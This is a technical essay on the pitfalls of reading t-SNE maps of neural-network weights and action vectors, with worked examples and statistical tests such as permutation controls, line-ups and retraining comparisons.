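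That is true in a weak sense, but the demonstrations already differ, since opening a door and picking an object from a bin involve different objects and movements. The hypernetwork computes each layer's adapter weights as a linear function of an encoded demonstration, so the map largely shows the encoded demonstrations. An untrained hypernetwork might separate many of the tasks too. Comparing this map with one of the untrained network's outputs, or of the demonstrations themselves, would show how much training added.

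The separation also doesn't mean that the adapters work. The five test tasks stood apart on the map, but before further training the policy succeeded in only about 12% of attempts at them, compared with 89% for the training tasks. Success rates after further training on the test tasks are better evidence that the generated weights are useful. Policies that started from generated adapters succeeded 80% of the time, compared with about 15% for those that started from random adapters.

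*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (Fehr and Torr, 2026) comes closer to separating what a generator is given from what it infers. Each of its networks applies a rule to a row of coloured cells, such as flipping a pattern or moving a block three places. These networks are not policies trained by reinforcement learning. The hypernetwork takes three examples of a rule and generates 1,204 weights for a small network that should apply the rule to new rows.

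Fehr and Torr trained two versions on 14 rules. One also received the rule's identity, in the form of a fixed random vector that they added to the hypernetwork's summary of the examples. The other had to rely on the examples. On t-SNE maps of the generated weights, the rules formed completely separate groups in the first version and partly overlapping ones in the second. Fehr and Torr also used a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to identify the rule from the weights:

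| | Identity and examples | Examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Rules identified by linear probe | 100% | 60.9% |
| Correct answers, familiar rules | 93.0% | 57.4% |
| Correct answers, rules left out of training | 0.3% | 9.1% |

The perfect score is less informative than the 93%. A hypernetwork that ignored the examples would produce exactly one set of weights per rule, 14 in all, and a probe could easily tell them apart because the 14 identity vectors differ. The probe could therefore score 100% even if the hypernetwork had inferred nothing. The 93% of correct answers shows that these weights implement the rules, which can't be concluded from the clusters.

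The 60.9% is more meaningful, since guessing among 14 rules would give about 7% and the information can only have come from the examples. The overlaps were mainly among related rules, such as moving a block by different distances. Fehr and Torr take this as a sign that related functions have similar weights. They may be right, but examples of related rules also look alike, and a hypernetwork that fails to distinguish two rules will give them similar weights by mistake. The modest share of correct answers suggests this happened at least sometimes.

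The version with the tidier map was also worse at rules it had not seen. This may be partly because it had always received an identity vector in training but received zeros when tested on these rules. The other version's 9.1% is less impressive than it looks, because about three quarters of it comes from a single rule, copying a pattern, whose multicoloured variant was still in the training set.

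The last layer of the hypernetwork combines only eight values to produce all 1,204 weights, so the generated networks all lie in a space of at most eight dimensions. Fehr and Torr also trained small networks directly, without a hypernetwork. A map of those would be a harder test of whether networks with related functions have similar weights, but networks with the same function could still appear far apart because their units are in a different order.

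### Comparing behaviour instead

In *Emergence of Chemotactic Strategies with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tovey, Lohrmann and Holm (2024) avoided the reordering problem by mapping what policies do. They trained policies for simulated microscopic swimmers that search for the source of a chemical. A swimmer can move forward, turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise or do nothing, and its only input is the latest change in concentration.

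Tovey and colleagues fed every successful policy the same range of inputs, from −10 to 10, and recorded the probabilities of the four actions. They joined these probabilities into one list per policy and ran t-SNE on the lists. Each point on the map is still a whole policy, but its position does not depend on how the network stores that policy. Because these policies take only one input, a fixed set of test values can cover the entire range. This would be impossible for a policy that takes images.

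The map showed four groups, one of them apparently split in two. Tovey and colleagues then applied k-means to the original lists of probabilities and described three main strategies:

| Strategy | Behaviour | Share of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Run and rotate | Swim forward when the concentration rises, turn when it falls | 83.5% |
| Gradient gliding | Swim forward most of the time, turn only when the change is very small | 12.9% |
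| Brownian piloting | Swim forward when the concentration rises, otherwise drift | 3.6% |

Clustering the original lists is better than clustering the map. But the researchers chose four clusters because they had seen four groups, so k-means doesn't confirm that number. K-means also had to place every policy in one of the four clusters, including some rare strategies that fit none of them.

There are four clusters but only three strategies, perhaps because "run and rotate" covers two clusters. Each policy of this type turned only clockwise or only anticlockwise, and the two directions were equally common. Mirror-image policies have very different action probabilities, although a biologist would call them the same strategy.

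The three strategies also produced almost identical paths through the water. Fraschini and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which nearly identical actions lead to different states. A map of action probabilities is therefore suitable for studying how a policy decides, while a map of visited states is better for studying where its decisions lead.

*General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) uses t-SNE to map policies by the states they reach. Its maps include 500 checkpoints from each reinforcement-learning run, as well as policies with different network architectures produced by evolutionary algorithms. A map of raw weights couldn't show these together because they have different numbers of parameters. The policies from one evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, form a smaller cloud than the others only because its training stopped earlier and left fewer checkpoints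 to plot.

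## Why can t-SNE show clusters that the weights barely contain?

t-SNE can draw two tight, widely separated groups of actions even if all their weight vectors are almost equally far apart. This happens because its first stage, which turns distances into neighbour probabilities, discards any amount that all the squared distances have in common. Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE finds clusters in data that contain them. The proofs don't work in reverse, so a clear cluster on the map doesn't imply a clear cluster in the weights.

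### What the guarantees cover

The proof by Linderman and Steinerberger concerns early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE strengthens all attractions. It assumes that the table of neighbour probabilities already contains clusters. Every pair of points in the same cluster must have a probability p_ij of at least 1/(10n × the cluster's size), all the dots must start close to the centre, and the step size must suit the exaggeration factor. Each cluster on the map then shrinks exponentially fast until its diameter is at most

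c × h × (α Σ_j p_ij + 1/n), where j runs over the points in other clusters

Here α is the exaggeration factor, h is the step size and c is a constant. If the points have many neighbours outside their own cluster, the sum is large and the bound rules out very little.

Two clusters could still shrink onto the same spot on the map, although a random start makes this very unlikely. Arora and colleagues ruled this out by adding conditions on the distances between data points. Within a cluster, no squared distance may fall far below a typical value b, and each point must be within a squared distance of b from more than half of its cluster. Squared distances between clusters must exceed b by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of points. If no cluster is too small, t-SNE then very probably produces a map where any two points in the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either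 is from any point outside that cluster.

Clusters can meet these conditions even when they are barely separated. For round Gaussian clouds, the required distance between centres grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions (ignoring logarithmic factors), while the radius of each cloud grows with the square root. With enough dimensions, the guarantee therefore covers clouds whose centres are much closer together than their radius, and whose points are nearly as far from one another as from points in the next cloud. In one demonstration, t-SNE separated ten such clouds with centres half a radius apart, while PCA merged them into a uniform mass.

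That result is impressive for anyone looking for faint clusters, but it also means a clean map looks much the same whether the clusters were obvious or barely there.

### How a constant disappears

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, studied the reverse question of what a clustered map implies about the data. Their main results follow from a short calculation. Add a constant C to every squared distance, and each term in the neighbour probabilities becomes

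exp(−(d²_ij + C) / 2σ_i²) = exp(−C / 2σ_i²) × exp(−d²_ij / 2σ_i²)

The first factor is the same for every neighbour j, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator. The bandwidth search therefore stops at the same σ_i as before, and the probabilities and the best possible maps are unchanged.

The table shows the effect of adding 1,000 in the example with three steering and three braking actions. The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. For each point, it is the average distance to the nearest other group minus the average distance within the point's own group, divided by the larger of these two averages. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.

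| | Original | 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a family | 1.00 | 31.64 |
| Distance between families | 3.00 | 31.76 |
| Silhouette score of the weights | 0.67 | 0.004 |
| Neighbour probability of each family member | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| Gap between families on the ideal map | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Silhouette score of the ideal map | 1 | 1 |

Bergam and colleagues proved that any data set with clusters has an "impostor" whose silhouette score is as small a fraction of the original's as one likes, yet t-SNE has exactly the same solutions for both at every perplexity. They built an impostor of a real data set with 2,638 cells and obtained a practically indistinguishable map. The impostor kept the order of the distances, so each cell had the same nearest neighbours. The map showed those neighbours correctly but exaggerated how much closer they were than the other cells.

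Weight vectors can naturally acquire such a constant if each action's vector has a private component, a part perpendicular to everything in the other actions' vectors, and all the private components have length √(C/2). The squared distance between any two actions then grows by C/2 + C/2 = C. For C = 1,000, each private component is 22.4 long, and the original differences between the six actions account for only 0.6% of the total variance. PCA would still separate the families on its first axis, but that axis would hold 20.4% of the variance and each of the other four 19.9%, so a reader who saw those figures would know how weak the pattern was.

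Random starting weights are an approximate private component because independent random vectors with 512 entries are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. If every row of the output matrix still contains a random part of length 1, and training has put a distance of 1 between the part shared by the steering actions and the part shared by the braking actions, then the squared distances are about 2 within families and 3 between them. The silhouette score is then only 0.18. Adding 2 to every squared distance has no effect on t-SNE, so apart from small random variations, the result is the same as if the squared distances were 0 and 1.

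Whether this is a fault depends on the question. Bergam and colleagues note that ignoring a constant may help to filter out high-dimensional noise. When they sampled two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more uniform as the dimension rose, but the maps hardly changed. Filtering out what remains of the random initialization probably helps someone who wants to know whether training gave the steering actions anything in common. But the private components still count in full when the network computes its logits, so two actions that appear together on the map can have very different probabilities. The map can show that the vectors share a component, but not how much of each vector it makes up.

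Adding exactly the same constant to every squared distance between points requires nearly as many dimensions as there are points. An Atari network has enough dimensions, but the Diplomacy network doesn't because it has far more orders than features, although the random parts of its weights can add a nearly constant amount. Running PCA first also prevents the constant from cancelling exactly. In tests on 1,000 points, Bergam and colleagues still found similar maps for data with very different degrees of clustering.

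### Groups among random rows

Even if the weights contain no shared component, t-SNE still assigns each row some neighbours. The squared distance between two random Gaussian rows is a sum of 512 independent terms, and its standard deviation is √(2/512), or 6.25%, of its mean. Taking the square root roughly halves this variation, so the distances vary by only about 3%.

The bandwidth search magnifies these differences. With 18 such rows and a perplexity of 5, an action's nearest neighbour is typically about 5% closer than the average of the other 17. The search narrows the curve until only five neighbours effectively count, so the nearest one receives about half of the probability. The two actions may well lie side by side on the map, and a reader can't tell from the map whether they are close by chance or because the network learned to treat them as similar.

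Bergam and colleagues proved that any two maps t-SNE could produce from the same number of points, however different they look, can come from two data sets whose squared distances differ by no more than 1%, or by any smaller margin. In one example, they very slightly changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points and obtained strikingly different maps. In another, almost uniform distances produced two clear clusters. They designed these changes to mislead, so the experiments don't establish how often random weights produce such neat maps. But they do show that t-SNE is poorly suited to the evenly spaced action vectors that Zhou and colleagues found in some policy networks.

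Structure without training can also come from the input. This probably happened in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, where one untrained network received compressed codes of camera images. The researchers recorded activations during three successful attempts to pick up an object with a simulated robot arm, projected them to three dimensions with PCA (not t-SNE) and coloured each point by reward. States with similar rewards lay together under four different ways of drawing the random weights, two of them deliberately unusual.

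Part of this pattern may also come from the recordings, since successive moments in one attempt look alike and tend to earn similar rewards. Similar inputs can also produce structure in maps of the card vectors based on pictures and rules text, and of weights generated from demonstrations, but not in a map of output rows, because the rows receive no input.

### Outliers that disappear

t-SNE doesn't reliably place an action with very unusual weights far from the rest, because each point's neighbour probabilities must sum to one no matter how remote the point is.

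Suppose the cart has a seventh action, sounding the horn, whose vector is 100 away from each of the other six. Because these distances are equal, each of the six receives a probability of 1/6. After averaging the two directions, the horn has a similarity of 0.012 with every steering and braking action. A steering and a braking action have a similarity of 0.0055, although they are only 3 apart. The best map would therefore tend to place the horn between the two families, closer to each than they are to one another.

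Bergam and colleagues measured a point's remoteness as the width of the empty strip between it and all the other points, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if that diameter is less than 1). They proved that, for large data sets, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3 on a finished t-SNE map, however large it is in the data. In practice it rarely exceeded 0.2. They also tested financial data in which 50 of 5,050 points were fraudulent and lay outside the normal range. PCA kept most of the fraudulent points separate from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

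t-SNE can also hide real clusters when a point lies near the mean of the data. In a cloud with thousands of dimensions, the mean is about 30% closer to every point than the points are to one another, so a point placed there becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. Adding one such "poison point" to 400 points from two Gaussian clouds removed the two clusters from the t-SNE plot, and the same happened with 5,000 points. UMAP was less affected by a single poison point but hid distant outliers much as t-SNE did.

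On news articles about five topics, adding 10% poison points could halve the map's silhouette score, but adding 50% distant outliers did not damage the clusters. Failing to see clusters is therefore also weak evidence that none exist, since one badly placed action may be hiding them.

### Sizes, gaps and positions

Even if the clusters are real, their size on the map is a poor guide to their size in the weights. t-SNE sets a separate bandwidth for each action, so loose and tight groups look alike. The area a cluster covers on the map mostly reflects how many points it contains.

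In the six-action example, the gap between the families doesn't depend on the weights at all. Each action has two neighbours at one distance and three at a greater distance, so the perplexity alone determines how the probability divides between them. Whether the families are 3 apart or 300 apart, the ideal map is the same:

| Perplexity | Gap between families on the ideal map |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.2 |
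| 3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 4.9 | 0.7 |

Real weights are less symmetrical, so the original distances somewhat affect the gaps. But a reader can't separate that effect from the effect of the setting, which means a wide gap isn't evidence that two groups are very different.

Position and orientation have even less meaning. Rotating or mirroring the whole map leaves every distance unchanged, so t-SNE's objective has the same value for either version. If "steer left" lands on the left side of the picture, it is a coincidence. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, says that t-SNE and UMAP coordinates are arbitrary and differ from run to run. It also calls the distances between groups on a UMAP plot meaningless, and suggests that such plots mainly give an impression of the number of cell types. For action vectors, even the number of clusters is doubtful, since the black cards formed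 two clusters in one run and a more connected group in others.

The random seed can also break up a continuous pattern. Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE with default settings on points along a straight line in three dimensions. The random start tangled the line during early exaggeration, and the later steps couldn't untangle it. If a policy's vectors for 200 steering angles lay in order from hard left to hard right, t-SNE could similarly break the sequence into pieces, and a reader might mistake the pieces for separate kinds of steering.

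### Short vectors and neglected actions

The less often a policy takes an action, the shorter the action's weight vector tends to stay, and short vectors can distort a t-SNE map. The examples below follow from the formulas for training and t-SNE, not from measurements on policy networks.

Suppose that training has left the cart with these vectors:

| Action | Vector | Distance from "steer hard left" |
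|---|---|---|
| Steer left (used often) | (3, 0) | 2.00 |
| Steer hard left (used sometimes) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Brake (used rarely) | (0, 0.3) | 1.04 |

The two left turns respond to the same feature, but steering hard left is closer to braking than to the other left turn. Its neighbour on the map would reflect how often the policy uses the actions more than what it uses them for. The distances do describe behaviour, since a difference in length produces a difference in probability, but a reader looking for related actions would draw the wrong conclusion from them.

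Expanding the squared distance shows why short vectors are so influential. It equals ‖w_i‖² + ‖w_j‖² − 2 w_i · w_j. For a given action i, the first term is the same for every neighbour and cancels like any other constant, which leaves

p(j|i) proportional to exp[(2 w_i · w_j − ‖w_j‖²) / 2σ_i²]

If an action's vector is roughly perpendicular to all the others, its dot products with them are close to zero, and its nearest neighbour is whichever other action has the shortest vector.

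A policy might have 18 actions whose vectors are mutually perpendicular, so no two point in similar directions. It uses 14 of them regularly, and their vectors have length 3. It rarely uses the other four, whose vectors have hardly changed since the start of training and have length 0.5. The squared distance is 18 between two regular actions, 9.25 between a regular and a rarely used one, and 0.5 between two rarely used ones. At a perplexity of 5, each regular action gives 96% of its neighbour probability to the four rarely used actions. The map would probably show those four as a tight group in the middle, with the others spread around them. They act like the poison points, and they could hide real groups among the regular actions.

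Differences in length alone can create a visible cluster. Arora and colleagues proved this for large, high-dimensional data sets made of two Gaussian clouds with the same centre and the same number of points, one between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other. t-SNE makes the narrower cloud visible as a cluster, although its points share no direction. Random output rows drawn at two different scales would fit this description. If half of a recommendation policy's catalogue had kept its small starting weights and the other half had grown in random directions, a map could group the items with small weights as if they formed a category.

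A cluster of neglected actions can be hard to recognise because the actions often have something else in common. A cart seldom needs to steer hard left, steer hard right or reverse, and a person might label that group "emergency manoeuvres". The network may not have learned anything about emergencies, even though the label is accurate.

### Choosing a plot and naming its clusters

People add to these problems by deciding what the groups mean only after seeing the map. Two random actions from the 18 in Atari have a 13 in 17 chance, or 76%, of sharing at least one of three properties: horizontal joystick position, vertical joystick position or button state. For three random actions, the chance that all of them share at least one of these properties is still 34%. A viewer who also accepts labels such as "diagonal moves" or "opposite moves" will explain even more of the accidental groups.

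In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) counts t-SNE plots among the explanations produced after a model has been trained, and warns that such explanations can be plausible but misleading. He recommends that papers state a clear objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it. This recommendation is still reasonable ten years later, and many published plots would not satisfy it.

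The problem extends beyond machine learning. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, most of which used PCA, and found that misinterpretation was common. Researchers often treated a projection as an improvised statistical test, with visible separation as the evidence. In one common workflow, they check that the plot separates groups they already know about, then colour it by other variables to look for new patterns. Someone reading a plot of actions this way would see that it separates left from right and then trust every other pattern in it.

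Another of their examples shows how the choice of method can depend on the result. Researchers studying turmeric plants tried PCA, which couldn't clearly distinguish three species, and did not print the plot. They then used a supervised method, which takes the species labels into account, and reported that it could distinguish them.

Choosing the perplexity by eye has a similar effect. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents that defeat a simulated robot by moving in ways that confuse its policy. In a penalty shootout, for example, the opponent never stands up. To find out why this works, they recorded 128 activations from the robot's policy network at 5,000 moments against each opponent and made t-SNE maps with perplexities of 5, 10, 20, 50, 75, 100, 250 and 1,000. They kept 250 because it gave the clearest picture, with a moderate number of distinct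 clusters.

If a striking pattern had a 10% chance of appearing by accident at each setting, and the eight maps were independent, the chance of at least one such pattern would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The maps come from the same data, so the real increase is smaller, but picking the clearest map still makes it more likely that the pattern shown depends on the setting. Gleave and colleagues deserve credit for reporting all eight values, which few papers do.

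Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the chosen map. They also fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussians to the activations recorded against a normal opponent, choosing the number with a standard statistical criterion and held-out data. Activations against the confusing opponent were the least likely under this model, which supports the separation on the map. These activations also looked more widely dispersed on the map than those against an opponent that moves at random, but this observation is much less reliable because t-SNE does not preserve how widely a group of points is spread.

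## How can a pattern in the map be tested?

Most checks of a pattern on an action map don't use the map. The pattern is believable if the original weights contain it, comparable weights without it rarely score as high on the same measure, and newly trained networks show it again. If changing the weights also has the effect expected from the pattern, the pattern matters for behaviour.

| Step | Explanation it rules out |
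|---|---|
| 1. Write down the action families before making the map | The viewer chose the families to fit the picture |
| 2. Measure the grouping in the original dimensions | The projection created the groups |
| 3. Compare with shuffled labels, untrained weights and shuffled weights | Chance or the general spread of the weights gives the same score |
| 4. Repeat the map with other seeds and perplexities | The picture depends on one lucky setting |
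| 5. Train several networks and correlate their distance tables | The random start of one training run produced the pattern |
| 6. Change action vectors and measure behaviour | The pattern exists but makes no difference to the policy |

Researchers should choose the action families before they see the map, because seeing it can influence their choice. The families should come from a source other than the network, such as the game's manual or the measured effects of the actions. It also helps to fix the distance measure and the number of neighbours at this stage, because someone who tries three distance measures with four neighbour counts has 12 chances of finding a good score.

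### Forty actions in four families

Suppose that the warehouse cart has 40 actions, ten each for steering, braking, reversing and signalling. For every action, find the five others with the closest vectors, using centred rows and all the original dimensions. The score is the share of these neighbours that belong to the action's own family:

A = (1/nk) Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ N_k(i)} 1[f(i) = f(j)]

Here n is 40, k is 5, N_k(i) is the set of action i's k nearest neighbours, and f(i) is its family. The bracket equals 1 if the two families match and 0 otherwise.

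Each action has 39 possible neighbours, nine of them from its own family. If the families were unrelated to the weights, A would average 9/39, or about 23%. Suppose the measured value of A is 60%. Then 120 of the 200 neighbours belong to the same family as their action, compared with about 46 expected by chance.

A label-permutation test estimates how often chance would do as well. The vectors and their neighbours stay as they are, while a program deals out the 40 family labels again at random and recalculates A. After R such shuffles, r of which score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

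p = (1 + r) / (1 + R)

The shuffled scores would lie close to 23%. If half of the neighbour relations are mutual, the standard deviation of these scores is about 3.4 percentage points, so a score of 60% is almost 11 standard deviations above chance. Probably none of 9,999 shuffles would reach 60%, and p would then be 1/10,000.

With too few actions, even a perfect grouping can't give a low p-value. Six actions can be split into two families of three in only ten ways, so chance alone would produce a perfect grouping one time in ten. Eight actions can be split into two families of four in 35 ways, which lowers the p-value of a perfect grouping to about 0.03.

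For the 40 actions, a positive result would show that the families are related to the distances between weights, but not that there are four clusters. The average of 60% could come from two families that score 97% and two that score 23%, so reporting each family separately is better. Adding a constant to all the squared distances affects neither the score nor t-SNE, so a silhouette score for the original weights is worth printing beside this score.

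The test also doesn't separate an action's purpose from how often the policy takes it. If the signalling actions are all rare, their vectors may lie close together because training has hardly moved them. One remedy is to sort the actions into bands by frequency and shuffle labels only within each band. But if each band contains one whole family and no other actions, these shuffles change nothing, and the weights alone can't show whether purpose or frequency explains the pattern.

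Frequency can also hide a pattern. If the ten signalling vectors are so short that they become the nearest neighbours of every vector, signalling scores about 100% and the other families about 0%. The average is 25%, which looks like chance.

### Untrained and shuffled weights

Untrained networks are an easy control for a family score. Their output rows are normally independent random vectors, so the average score over many untrained networks should be about 23%. A clearly different average points to a mistake in the code or to action vectors that contained information before training. Vectors built from descriptions of the actions can contain such information, much as compressed images gave structure to an untrained policy network's activations. The most useful untrained network is the trained network before its first update, because comparing the two shows what training changed.

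If the claim is only that the map has four clusters, there are no labels to shuffle. The control then has to shuffle the weights, and the result depends on how:

| Shuffle | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| All entries of the output matrix | The overall distribution of the weights | Row lengths, column scales and shared patterns |
| Entries within each column | How much each feature's weights vary between actions | Patterns that several actions share across features |
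| Entries within each row | The length of each action's vector | The vector's direction |

The column shuffle is probably the best default because a few features with large weights can dominate all the distances. The row shuffle is useful when neglected actions are the main worry. If a tight group still appears after this shuffle, vector length is enough to explain it.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) give a good example of such controls in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They asked whether a network's neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside and weak connections between them. The same reasoning applies to clusters of action vectors, although those are grouped by similarity rather than connection strength, and all the networks in the paper classify images or solve other supervised tasks.

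They treated each neuron as a point in a graph and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, divided the neurons into 12 groups, and the researchers scored the division by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, X̄_i) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i, X̄_i) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i, and vol(X_i) is the total strength of all its neurons' connections, with those inside the group counted from both ends. A lower value means clearer groups. Dividing this value by 12 gives the average share of connection strength that leaves a group.

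Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with untrained networks and with 50 copies of itself with the weights shuffled within each layer. The table shows average results for networks with four hidden layers, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Dropout switches off random units during training, L1 regularisation pushes weights towards zero, and pruning here removes 90% of the weights.

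| Training method | Untrained n-cut | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.2–10.4 | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 regularisation | 10.2–10.4 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| Dropout and pruning | 10.2–10.4 | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |

The networks with L1 regularisation show why one control is not enough. They look well clustered compared with untrained networks, but shuffling their weights makes the groups much clearer. Their low n-cut therefore came from the distribution of the weights, and the weights' actual arrangement raised it.

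The networks with dropout and pruning pass both comparisons, and their n-cut is more than 20 standard deviations below that of their shuffles. But the effect is modest despite its tiny p-value, since about 70% of the average group's connection strength still goes outside the group, compared with 77% after shuffling.

Another control separated the effect of learning from that of training alone. On 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning none of 20 was more clustered than all its shuffles. When the researchers reduced the set to 3,000 images and trained for longer, all ten networks without dropout memorised it, and each was more clustered than all its shuffles. Clustering evidently accompanied learning. For a policy network, one could train a comparison agent with rewards unrelated to its actions. Any action clusters that still appear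 can't reflect knowledge of which actions lead to reward.

The findings did not hold for every network. Most small and most medium-sized convolutional networks, a type designed for images, failed to beat their shuffles. Of six large published image classifiers, five beat all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth's p-value of 0.02 implies that it beat 99. The results also depended on the number of groups. When the algorithm used two groups instead of 12, none of 40 pruned networks was more clustered than all its shuffles, so testing only two groups would have suggested that the weights had no such structure.

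### Does the map keep the neighbours?

Even if the weights contain the families, the map may not show them correctly. The simplest measure of how faithful the map is is the share of each action's nearest neighbours in the weights that are also its nearest neighbours on the map. If three of an action's five nearest neighbours are the same in both, its share is 60%. If the actions were placed at random, the average share would be 5/39, or 13%.

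Precision and recall measure two kinds of error in a map. Precision is the share of neighbours on the map that are real neighbours, and recall is the share of real neighbours that the map keeps. Suppose an action appears in a cluster with nine others, and four of its five real neighbours are among them. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, but precision is 4/9, or 44%. A reader who assumed that all nine were similar to the action would be wrong about five of them. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) uses precision and recall to validate projections, and *Choosing Better NLDR Layouts by Evaluating the Model* (2025) evaluates competing layouts in the original high-dimensional space.

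A t-SNE map can be faithful even when the weights contain no meaningful pattern, because random weights also have nearest neighbours and t-SNE may keep many of them. Rank-based measures also don't detect exaggeration. If two data sets have the same order of distances and the same map, they get the same neighbour score, even if one has obvious clusters and the other hardly any. The Magic card map largely kept the order of distances from the empty hand, but that was no evidence for its colour groups.

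The next step is to repeat the map at several perplexities, each time from random starting positions. For 40 actions, perplexities of 5, 10 and 15 would be reasonable. The current scikit-learn default starts from the principal components, so changing the seed gives practically the same map every time, and that agreement is not evidence that the pattern is real.

Agreement between maps from different random starts doesn't prove that a pattern is real either. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with default settings on 31 data sets, up to 1,000 times each. On one artificial data set of circles, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On points from a single three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the runs were so alike that the median of 1,000 maps was almost identical to a single map, yet all the maps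 showed dense and sparse areas that came from noise in the sample.

Nylund and colleagues therefore recommend varying the data as well as the seed. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false detail without greatly affecting the average quality of the maps, but larger amounts damaged local neighbourhoods. They also tried leaving out part of the data. With 40 actions, one could leave out four at a time and check whether the remaining 36 still form the same groups. They tested only UMAP, but the same problem should affect t-SNE, because it also gives every point near neighbours. They also caution that quality scores are easy to manipulate, which is another reason to choose the score before seeing the results.

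### Picking the real map from a line-up

A line-up tests whether a pattern that a viewer sees in a plot could be due to chance. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) takes the idea from police identity parades. A program makes 19 control plots from data without the claimed structure and hides the real plot among them. A viewer who has never seen the real plot then picks the most unusual of the 20. If the real data are no different from the controls, the viewer has a one in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice has a p-value of 0.05.

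The controls for an action map depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is that colours group together, the controls can keep the real map's positions and shuffle the family colours. If the claim is about the map's shape, such as four separate clusters, all the points should be uncoloured, and each control should be a t-SNE map of freshly shuffled weights. The controls must also go through the same selection as the real map. An analyst who tried eight perplexities and kept the clearest picture must try all eight for each of the 19 controls and keep the clearest picture each time.

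Two biological examples show how easily groups can appear by chance. Buja and colleagues plotted 72 leukaemia patients using 3,571 gene measurements and a projection chosen to separate three types of the disease. Most of the plots with shuffled disease labels also showed separate groups, although the separation was strongest in the real plot. Cook's lecture slides, *Data Visualization* (2015), describe 48 wasps in four groups of 12, with 40 gene measurements per wasp. The groups looked distinct, but the plot was no different from plots with random labels. Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues studied this problem for data with many dimensions and few points in *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations* (2015). The leukaemia and wasp projections both used the group labels to find the best view. Since t-SNE doesn't use labels, it should separate them by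 chance less often, but it can still produce false clusters.

Several viewers can share the task. If K viewers each see m plots and x of them pick the real one, Cook gives the p-value as

P(X ≥ x) = Σ_{i=x}^{K} C(K,i) (1/m)^i (1 − 1/m)^{K−i}

where C(K,i) is the number of ways to choose i viewers from K. (The 2009 paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.) With five viewers and 20 plots, one correct pick has a p-value of 0.23, two have 0.023 and three have 0.0012.

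These values are probably too optimistic. The formula treats the viewers as independent, but they all see the same real map, and if it looks odd by accident, it will look odd to everyone. Adding viewers mainly guards against one person's poor eyesight or unusual taste. That is still worthwhile because individual skill varies substantially, according to *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014). The paper also reports that the position of the real plot among the controls made no difference.

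A viewer who picks the real plot may also have noticed a single stray point rather than the claimed clusters, so it helps to ask for the reason behind the choice. Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, point out that random control plots can contain striking patterns of their own. The test therefore measures whether the real plot differs from the controls, not whether it has a visible pattern. This is an advantage for a t-SNE map, because the interesting question is whether its clusters are any better than those in maps of shuffled weights.

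Software can replace the viewers in some cases. *Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2026) presents a computer-vision model that scores the visible pattern in residual plots, which statisticians use to check regression models. The p-value is the share of control plots that score at least as high as the real one. One plot had a funnel shape that many readers would take for a fault in the regression model, but its p-value was 0.25. The researchers trained the vision model on residual plots, so it can't be applied as is to t-SNE maps. For action families, the neighbour score A does a similar job with less effort.

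### Training the network again

Every test so far uses a single set of trained weights. Finding out whether the pattern is typical requires training several networks from different random starting weights. Their hidden units will be in different orders, so the comparison has to use the distances between each network's action vectors instead of the vectors themselves.

Forty actions form 780 pairs, so each network has a table of 780 distances. A rank correlation between two tables shows whether pairs that are close in one network are also close in the other. Under the usual formula, any correlation above about 0.07 would count as significant, but the formula assumes 780 independent values, and each action is involved in 39 of the distances. A permutation test avoids this assumption by shuffling the names of the actions in one table, moving each action's whole row and column together, and recalculating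 the correlation.

A high correlation rules out the random start of a single run as the cause, but not action frequency, since the same actions may be rare in every run. A low correlation is harder to interpret because networks that behave alike can have different distances between their action vectors. Comparing the tables of behavioural distance would help. If those tables agree between networks and the weight distances don't, the policies have learned similar relationships between actions, but the map of weights shows them poorly.

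### Changing the weights

The last step is an experiment on the network. If two action vectors are close because the policy treats the actions alike, replacing both with their average should change little. The table shows what happens to the original four-action cart when both the vectors and the biases of two actions are averaged:

| | Original | Two left turns averaged | Steer left and brake averaged |
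|---|---|---|---|
| Goal to the left: chance of either left turn | 92.2% | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Way blocked: chance of braking | 82.6% | 83.4% | 36.8% |

Swapping the vectors and biases of two actions is even simpler to analyse, because in any state the two actions exchange probabilities exactly and no other action's probability changes. If the cart's "steer left" and "brake" are swapped, it will steer left into an obstacle 82.6% of the time.

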